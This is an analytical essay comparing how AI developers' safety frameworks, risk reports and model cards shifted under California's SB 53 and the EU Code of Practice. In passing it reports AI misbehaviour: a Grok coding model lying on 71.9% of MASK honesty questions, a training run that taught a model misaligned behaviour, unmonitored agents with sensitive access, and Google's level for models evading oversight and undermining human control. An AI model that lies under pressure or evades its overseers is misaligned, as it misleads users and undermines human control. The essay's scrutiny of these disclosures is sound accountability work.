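Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that it was finding this harder to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and moved the duty to make such a case into the recommendations for the industry. A critic of the rewrite would expect this, but it is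 also consistent with Karnofsky's argument. If a finding of danger also brought legal consequences, there would presumably be more pressure not to make one.

The ability to revise its policy quickly is a weaker reason for Anthropic to have two documents. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, but SB 53 would have let it revise a legal framework just as often. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the voluntary policy, even if readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

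A voluntary policy also carries legal risk, because California's ban on misleading statements covers it. Anthropic can change the plans in that policy without being fined, but it takes a legal risk if it misdescribes what it is doing now.

### Risk Reports

In version 3.0 Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. For each kind of threat, Anthropic presents its test results and other evidence, its safeguards and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

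In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what it had written in the previous one, and any roadmap goals it missed. This makes it hard to copy one report into the next.

Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law or to protect public safety, privacy or its intellectual property. Since version 3.4 it has had to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it covers.

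The conditions that oblige Anthropic to get an outside review are narrow:

- The report must cover a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by machines has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- The redactions must be so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, makes that judgement.

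Both conditions have to hold. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down. Since April, though, the trust has been able to request a review at any time. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

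Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February. It doesn't seem to have met the conditions for a compulsory review, but METR reviewed one section anyway, with access to unpublished material. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, which METR could determine only because Anthropic had published an argument specific enough to check.

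### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), and describes an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The report covers the period up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. Anthropic had introduced this allowance only a week before the cut-off date, to make thorough reports easier to write.

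Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. Anthropic believes AI makes its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

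The report also lists mistakes. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has headings for a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and for unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treats the gap in biological safeguards as the most serious item. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to rud.is, Anthropic didn't notice the gap during those eleven months, and disclosing it meant concluding in hindsight that the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was higher than it had thought.

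When Anthropic promised in February 2026 to maintain its classifiers, some of its traffic had been running without them for nine months. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so this may not have broken the letter of the promise, but the gap doesn't seem to have been a deliberate exemption.

The gap helps test Gallagher's argument about audits. In March 2026, an auditor using the voluntary policy could have asked to see that the classifiers were running on every channel, and might have found the one where they weren't. If Gallagher is right that the compliance framework ties no safeguards to its tiers, an auditor using only that framework would have had little reason to check.

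### Where the information went

Williams and Freund say that the contents of the Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk that regulators are supposed to receive under SB 53, and with the reports that signatories of the Code of Practice are supposed to send to the AI Office. The public can therefore read, with redactions, much the same kind of information that the laws make available only to officials.

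Most of the information about Anthropic's biological safeguards is still public, but it is in the voluntary policy and the Risk Reports. Someone who reads only the compliance framework, as a person checking legal compliance might, will learn much less. The voluntary policy no longer includes the promise to stop training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and if Gallagher's description is accurate, neither does the compliance framework.

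The fullest versions of the Risk Reports go to the board, the trust, any outside reviewers and at least 200 employees. Until July, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to the unredacted text. They now get a version with minimal redactions.

SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to keep publishing Risk Reports, and the company could end them by revising its policy. It would still send quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public would have to rely on the compliance framework and the risk summaries in each release report.

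## Google DeepMind and xAI: company policy and legal framework in one document

Google DeepMind and xAI each publish a single safety framework that serves as both company policy and legal document. California can fine them for breaking it, and unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, they have no separate voluntary policy for more precise promises. If the threat of fines makes companies write vaguely, the effect should be visible in these documents.

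### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026, seven months after version 3.0, and was the only update without a press release. It calls the company "Google", where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind". It doesn't mention SB 53 or the EU AI Act, though one footnote links to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member notes that Google doesn't seem to have published a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomes this.

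The framework is built on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google recommends a security level for each.

Google's security recommendations became more specific. For models with dangerous CBRN, cyber or manipulation abilities, it used to recommend Security Level 2 on the research institute RAND's scale for protecting model weights. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google says the measures "may include" background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, so it hasn't promised any of them. It can also apply weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models.

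This change probably responds to both laws. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers.

Google also explains more clearly when it will reassess a model. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version after a "substantial modification", which means that the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and that Google believes this could undermine its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. SB 53 asks companies how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new release report, and the Code asks signatories to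 update a model report when their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. Google therefore answers California and Europe with one rule, which gives readers new information. The rule would be easier to check if it didn't depend partly on what Google believes.

Version 3.1 also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". The GovAI commentator likes the idea but points out that the tracked level for CBRN differs from the critical one only in that phrase, which Google doesn't explain. One possible reason for the new level is that SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm may be lower than what Google means by "severe". OpenAI dealt with the same problem by lowering its threshold for severe harm.

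The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around oversight and to work out the circumstances in which it is running. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. The commentator calls this wording notably vague and thinks this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. Google does promise periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it, including assessments of high-risk internal uses.

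The new governance section has the least substance. Google writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" governance structure with responsibilities "clearly defined" at all levels, but it doesn't name a committee or a job title, or explain who can block a release. SB 53 added a requirement that companies describe internal governance that ensures they carry out their own processes. Google restates that requirement, writing that its governance is "designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes".

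### xAI and the honesty test

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published three frameworks in less than a year. One number shows how they changed.

MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then ask it again in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

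In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions. California law did not require the company to publish such a rule, since SB 53 wasn't law yet.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days later, and reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than for its earlier model Grok 4. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It added that people were unlikely to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It didn't mention the limit.

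*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) pointed out that the rule had no exception for coding models or for models with weak abilities. It also criticized the rule itself. MASK mostly measures whether a model will put helpfulness ahead of honesty when told to argue for a conclusion, and a model hiding its own goals could do well on it. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so although Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, it was honest on only 14%.

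These criticisms seem right, so we can infer little from xAI's breach about how dangerous the model was. The rule was still informative, because it was precise enough for an outsider to catch the breach within days.

The limit also left unclear how to run the test. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, xAI's later model Grok 4 Fast lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, so whether it passed depended on the setting.

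xAI published its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In it, xAI (2025) declares that the framework complies with SB 53 and quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote. It kept the MASK limit in the same words, along with the sentence promising to add more thresholds. There are signs of hasty copying: a sentence about a biology test breaks off for the title of a research paper and what looks like a page number, then carries on. At the end, xAI attached a disclosure about its training data that a different Californian law requires.

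The December text still contained a lot of information. xAI named the four tests it used for weapons and hacking abilities, listed the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon on which it blocks detailed help, and named the organisations that helped it choose those steps. But it kept the same limit that one of its models had broken in August, and did not mention the breach. That breach had led to a critical blog post, and from January breaking the limit could lead to a fine.

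By April 2026 xAI was using a modified version of the test, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to that version.

The limit disappeared from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Company policy | Compliance with SB 53 | Compliance with "applicable laws", in the terms of the EU Code |
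| Risks | Malicious use; loss of control | The same, including SB 53's catastrophic risks | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Limit on lying in MASK | Fewer than 1 question in 2 | The same | None |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The same | None |
| Security | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information | The same | A goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers; two named security standards |

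The June text (xAI, 2026) doesn't mention SB 53 and no longer names any of the tests xAI uses. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but defines no tiers. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification. The June text contains neither a justification nor a list of changes, though xAI may have published them elsewhere.

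Much of the new wording comes from other organisations' documents. xAI's lists of ways to gather information, from web searches to "community consultations", and of ways to test a model closely follow lists of examples in the Code. Several other sentences match Google's framework, published ten weeks earlier. With the same awkward grammar, both companies call their text their "current understanding and approach of how" to anticipate severe risks. Both define harmful manipulation as the risk of highly manipulative models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". xAI credits the Code for the terminology in a footnote, but the Code defines harmful manipulation differently, as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs.

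A sentence that two companies with different models and safety teams can both use is close to boilerplate. Sharing a definition is harmless and even helps readers compare the companies. It is worse when xAI uses the Code's examples of what a company could do to describe what xAI does, because readers then can't tell which of those methods xAI has used.

The EU's influence did widen the document. xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also now says that frontier models can meaningfully help people carry out cyberattacks, whereas the December version relied on outside tests showing that xAI's own models were below the level of a human professional.

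The timing fits the theory that legal liability makes companies vaguer, since xAI dropped its numbers six months after California made them enforceable. xAI may instead have come to agree with its critics that MASK was a poor test, but it could then have set a limit on a better test. The objections to MASK also don't explain why xAI dropped the limit on biology and chemistry questions. xAI may send the AI Office a fuller version with numbers, as OpenAI does, but it doesn't describe the public text as a summary.

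### Meta's framework

Meta is a useful comparison because it didn't sign the Code. It can't avoid its duties under the AI Act by publishing its model weights, since the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* points out.

Meta doesn't mention any law in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, or in the announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It doesn't seem to have published a separate compliance document either.

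Meta's framework is probably also its legal framework, because much of it follows SB 53. Its threshold for training computation is nearly the same as California's. Meta promises to explain redactions as far as it safely can, to publish a justification when it changes the framework, and to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. It also gives staff a way to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is the wording of the law's whistleblower protections. Like Google, Meta will review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined", a test from the European Code.

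Meta leaves out harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all signed the Code, cover it in frameworks that Californians can read. This is some evidence that the stricter law can broaden a document written for several laws, although Anthropic, which also signed, appears to be an exception.

Meta's framework has more numbers than Google's or xAI's. For example, Meta rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if it succeeds at simple hacking challenges less than 75% of the time in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of attacks on its safeguards.

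Meta sets its own minimum on MASK. A model should score at least 40%, which presumably means it answers that share of questions honestly, so evasive answers wouldn't help it pass. The minimum applies only once a model has certain abilities, such as completing most software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. This rule is more sensible than xAI's, though Meta calls it illustrative and open to revision.

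Meta and Google also both describe AI progress as "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't define the phrase. Meta counts progress as accelerating if models master new benchmarks within six months of their release, across several fields and at least twice in a row. A borrowed phrase can therefore be informative if the company adds its own test.

However, the new version is more permissive. Meta (2025) changed the label on its critical threshold from "Stop development" in version 1.1 to "Develop with Mitigations" in version 2, and the label on its high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old labels were stricter than the rules under them, since Meta already planned to reduce the risk and then continue. Meta also broadened the thresholds to cover models that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, not only those that would "uniquely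 enable" it. Readers can see these changes because Meta lists them in a change log.

### METR's public-domain template

Companies can copy from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) instead of from each other. It is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, and METR waived its copyright, so anyone may reuse the text. The August 2025 version follows the EU Code, and METR added material for SB 53 in November.

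In the November version, METR marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which it added itself. No company discussed here does this in its public framework, though it would help readers tell the company's own choices from its responses to legal requirements. METR also drew on its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares what companies had already published, so some of the template originated with the companies.

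METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Some parts contain only a bracketed note telling the company to add its own justification. But METR's sample cyber tier is more precise than anything in Google's or xAI's framework. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If a company copied this definition, outsiders could test whether it kept its commitment.

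METR's definition of loss of control shares a phrase with the OpenAI and xAI frameworks. But METR took that definition from the Code, so the overlap doesn't show that either company used METR's template. Passages that METR wrote itself would be better evidence, but one of them, the eight-hour cyber tier, doesn't appear in Google's, xAI's or Meta's framework.

### Fuller frameworks with weak commitments

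The broadest assessment of these documents is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause.

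The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and kept individual grades confidential. One reviewer complained that Meta's thresholds were undisclosed, although Meta's framework contains several. The institute also concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

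The index can't show whether the law weakened the commitments, because the reviewers graded the frameworks without tracing where the wording came from. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework. xAI got its D while those limits were still in place, though one reviewer had already called them "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had clear authority to enforce them.

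## Model cards and release reports: what one company tells different readers

A model card covers one model, so it should be harder to fill with boilerplate than a safety framework. Google is a good test case because it has described its models to several audiences. It publishes model cards for customers and the public. In 2025 it also reported to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and answered 100 questions from researchers at Stanford and other universities. Some of the questions overlapped, so readers can compare the answers.

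### Three audiences and two subjects

The OECD publishes companies' reports under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Google (2025) filed a 28-page report on 22 April 2025 about the practices of the whole company. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose. For the index, *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Google's answers to questions about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 0 or 1 for each answer and the scorers' reasons.

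| | Model cards | Hiroshima report | Answers to Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gemini 2.5 Pro: kinds of data, such as web documents, code and video. Gemini 3.1 Pro: see the Gemini 3 Pro card | See the model cards and technical reports | The same kinds of data, acquired by "most of these industry methods" |
| Outside testing | Gemini 3.1 Pro: none mentioned | Independent groups tested Gemini 1.5 | Independent groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro; no names or numbers |

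The OECD asked whether Google provides information about the sources of its training data. Google replied in one sentence that the information was in its model cards and technical reports. This avoids repetition, but the answer is only as informative as the cards. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but still hadn't published a card for it.

Stanford's first question is more demanding. It lists ways of acquiring data: public datasets, web crawling, data from the developer's own products, licensing, having people create or label data, and having AI models generate it. The developer has to state which of these it uses, and any others. Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods" and gave examples of the kinds of data in its training set. It scored zero because it hadn't said which methods it used, and because "for example"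 left it unclear whether the description was complete.

The zero is fair because almost any large developer could sign that sentence, and Google could start or stop licensing data without having to change it. Two of Google's later answers are more informative and earned a point each. In one, it names its web crawlers and explains how websites can opt out. In the other, it says that earlier and current Gemini models generated some of the training data. On licensing, it says only that it doesn't publicly disclose the information. Someone who reads all the answers can therefore work out several of the methods, but not whether Google licenses data.

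Google argues that disclosing details about its training data would help attackers tamper with it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to another incentive for secrecy, the copyright lawsuits against several AI developers.

Google gave the OECD and Stanford nearly the same description of its outside testing. It said independent groups, including subject experts and "a government body", designed their own tests, and some worked on them full-time. It told the OECD that other groups spent "one to two days per week" testing Gemini 1.5, but told Stanford only that other groups worked part-time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hours may have become less regular, but the newer wording would fit almost any part-time schedule.

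Google told Stanford that it paid the groups, that they could switch off the model's safety filters, and that they wrote their reports independently. It left these details out of the same passage for the OECD. Google still scored zero on all three of Stanford's questions about outside testing, because it didn't name the testers or say how many there were. A developer with no outside testers could have earned two of those three points by saying so.

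The names may not be very secret. Google's unnamed government body may be the UK AI Security Institute, whose announcement *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions the two organisations' "existing work together on frontier model testing".

Copying between the two documents also led Google to answer the wrong question. Google had told the OECD that it takes "a scientific approach to mapping AI risks" and turns the results into a list of risk types. When Stanford asked which of Google's safeguards deal with which risks, Google sent nearly the same paragraph, which scored zero. Presumably the word "mapping" made the paragraph look suitable.

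In another case, Google's wording became vaguer. It told the OECD that it releases models in stages, first to internal testers, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users. For Stanford it listed the same stages, but wrote that "as appropriate" its approach "may start" with internal testing. Stanford still gave it the point, although its rule requires the stages that the particular model went through. So an answer can get a point on the index without being informative.

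### What the Stanford index found

The 2025 index covers 13 companies and their main models as of May 2025. Of its 100 questions, 34 are about the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its use after release. Seven companies prepared their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

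The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but only four met the standard for publishing results on risks when they released the model. Google was not one of them. It gave results for the severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, but no precise figures for most types of harmful content on its own list.

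The scores before and after the 17-point fall are not directly comparable, because only nine questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a developer used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even an incomplete one, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Some companies became less open. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit answers fell from 74% to 30%.

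### Other measurements of model cards

A company that ranks low on one measure of transparency can score high on another. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to judge whether the public documents for each of 50 AI models covered a topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. The evaluation cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, although it had tied for last place in the Stanford index.

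Both results can be right. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, whereas about a third of Stanford's questions are about data, computing power and other inputs. Stanford also scored xAI on Grok 3, while the Atlas review of leading developers' documents included the later Grok 4.1. Neither project tests whether a company's text would change if the facts did.

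Mamirov and colleagues also collected 947 different section names from model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes the cards hard to compare.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper by Chae, Kim and colleagues, looks at models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had some form of model card and 376 had material on safety. Much of that material was general, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model.

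Chae and colleagues also compared the wording of the cards by computer. Cards from the same developer tended to be worded alike, while a model's popularity barely predicted how much its card covered. Developers would produce this pattern if they reused a template from model to model. But models from the same developer often have a lot in common, so similar cards may also be accurate.

### A model card under SB 53

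Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long. It doesn't mention SB 53, but it can serve as the release report and includes most of what the law requires.

The most informative part is a table of results for five kinds of severe risk. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 on a scale where 1 is human performance, up from 1.04 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no other model had done consistently. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached any Critical Capability Level, though in cybersecurity it had passed the lower "alert threshold" that triggers extra testing.

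These results are specific to this model. But SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part, and the card doesn't mention any. It describes human testing by specialists outside the model's development team, who appear to be Google staff. The card also doesn't list the languages the model supports, which the law requires too. Google may have published the summary and the list elsewhere.

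Ten entries in the card, including those on architecture, training data, hardware, software and known limitations, refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Referring to an older card is better than copying it, because people can see how old the information is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also promised more information about training data than earlier cards had contained. However, Google doesn't say whether it checked that each entry still holds. A model's architecture may well stay the same from one version to the next, but a model that performs much better probably has somewhat different limitations.

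Google also carried over some footnotes that no longer fit. One explains a layout change in the card for 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older model. Another describes improvements "compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro", but the table above it compares the new model with Gemini 3 Pro.

For details of the risk tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, whose detailed results are for the previous model. Part of that report still applies, since it explains how Google works out which attacks a model might help with, and those scenarios don't change with every release. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called Google's summary of the new results "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be among the most capable in the world.

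### What the EU asks for

The Model Report that signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office must contain:

- a description of the model, including its training method and data, its expected uses, and how it differs from the company's other models
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what would make those reasons fail
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
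- the safeguards and security measures
- reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The test samples would be very hard to replace with boilerplate, since a company can produce them only by running the test. The public may not see them, because a published summary only outlines the results and safeguards, and companies can remove sensitive material.

The Code's separate chapter on transparency contains a Model Documentation Form. Companies use it to record the model's size and architecture, how they trained it, how much computation and energy the training took, and where the data came from. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or the businesses that build products on the model. The authorities receive their items on request. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing the form.

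The form's list of possible training data sources is similar to Stanford's and includes web crawling, user data, and private datasets from other companies. The developer marks each source it used, so "most of these" would not be an acceptable answer. If Google has filled in the form for its recent models, European regulators can find out whether it used private data from other companies, which Google wouldn't tell Stanford. The stricter requirement has probably produced a better answer, but the public can't read it.

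### When a company reuses one model's evaluation for another

Reusing text or measurements for a different model is riskier than reusing them for a different law, because the models may differ. Text reused for another law stays accurate because it is still about the same model.

The Code allows some reuse across models through its rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can compare a new model with an earlier reference model, which generally must have gone through the full risk assessment. For each risk, the company has to show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and that the company knows of no difference between the models that would be likely to increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have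 to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report either.

Relying on another model's risk evaluation makes sense when the new model is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the risk evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. Flash is the smaller model, so if Pro stayed below the danger levels, Flash probably would too. An evaluation of a weaker model can't show that a stronger one is safe.

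The dispute in February 2026 was about a stronger model. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends much more computing power on a question before answering. On 12 February Google released a new version, which its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls "a major upgrade". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no risk evaluations with it, though Google DeepMind had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for the previous generation's version.

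At the time, Google's Frontier Safety Framework promised an evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about this, Gallagher reports, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done extra safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz, Google's corrected position was that the framework didn't strictly require new testing, but the company had done some anyway and would share it shortly.

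A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said that the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think. Mowshowitz concludes that the new Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects the same. If so, Google's first reply was wrong, and people had been using a new model for a week while Google pointed to the evaluation of an older one. Since SB 53 requires the release report by the time of release, Google's report was arguably a week late.

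The Gemini 3.1 Pro card supports Google's claim that Deep Think was safe to launch. Google ran most of its risk tests in Deep Think mode, and the model stayed below every Critical Capability Level. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode when Google accounted for running cost. But nobody outside Google could check any of this on 12 February.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google when people still thought that Deep Think ran on the older model. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, and that it would be better for developers to account for heavy computing use when they first test a model. Mowshowitz agreed that developers should test for this, but pointed out that a company makes a model more dangerous in practice if it does the difficult work of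 scaling up and sells the result cheaply.

Brown's argument would justify reusing an evaluation only if the original tests had covered heavy computing use and the underlying model hadn't changed. The Code's rule would probably have excluded the new Deep Think too. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's, although Google could have argued that a puzzle test isn't relevant to severe risks.

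## Risk warnings in company annual reports

AI companies have been writing safety reports under legal duties for less than a year and a half. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to publish risk warnings since 2005. Researchers have measured the wording of tens of thousands of these companies' annual reports, so they can compare what companies wrote before and after a new rule and see how courts and investors responded.

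The warnings are part of the 10-K, the annual report that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a section headed "risk factors", the company has to explain the most significant risks of investing in its shares. Companies commonly warn that they would suffer if key staff left or if hackers stole their customers' data.

### Why lawyers prefer generic warnings

Risk factors also protect a company in court. When a company forecasts higher sales and then misses the forecast, shareholders who lost money may sue, saying the company misled them. Congress worried that such lawsuits were discouraging companies from making forecasts, so it created a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The safe harbour usually lets a court dismiss the claim early if the company published "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make its results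 differ from the forecast.

The congressional report on the act said that boilerplate would not qualify. The law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* describes it as well settled that a warning is inadequate if it would apply to any company.

A warning only protects a company against the events it covers. If a manufacturer warns that a strike at its Ohio plant could delay deliveries, and a flood then closes the plant, the warning doesn't help. If it had warned that events beyond its control could disrupt its operations, it would have had an argument in either case. Lori Zyskowski, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, acknowledged to FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, that fear of securities lawsuits largely drives what companies write.

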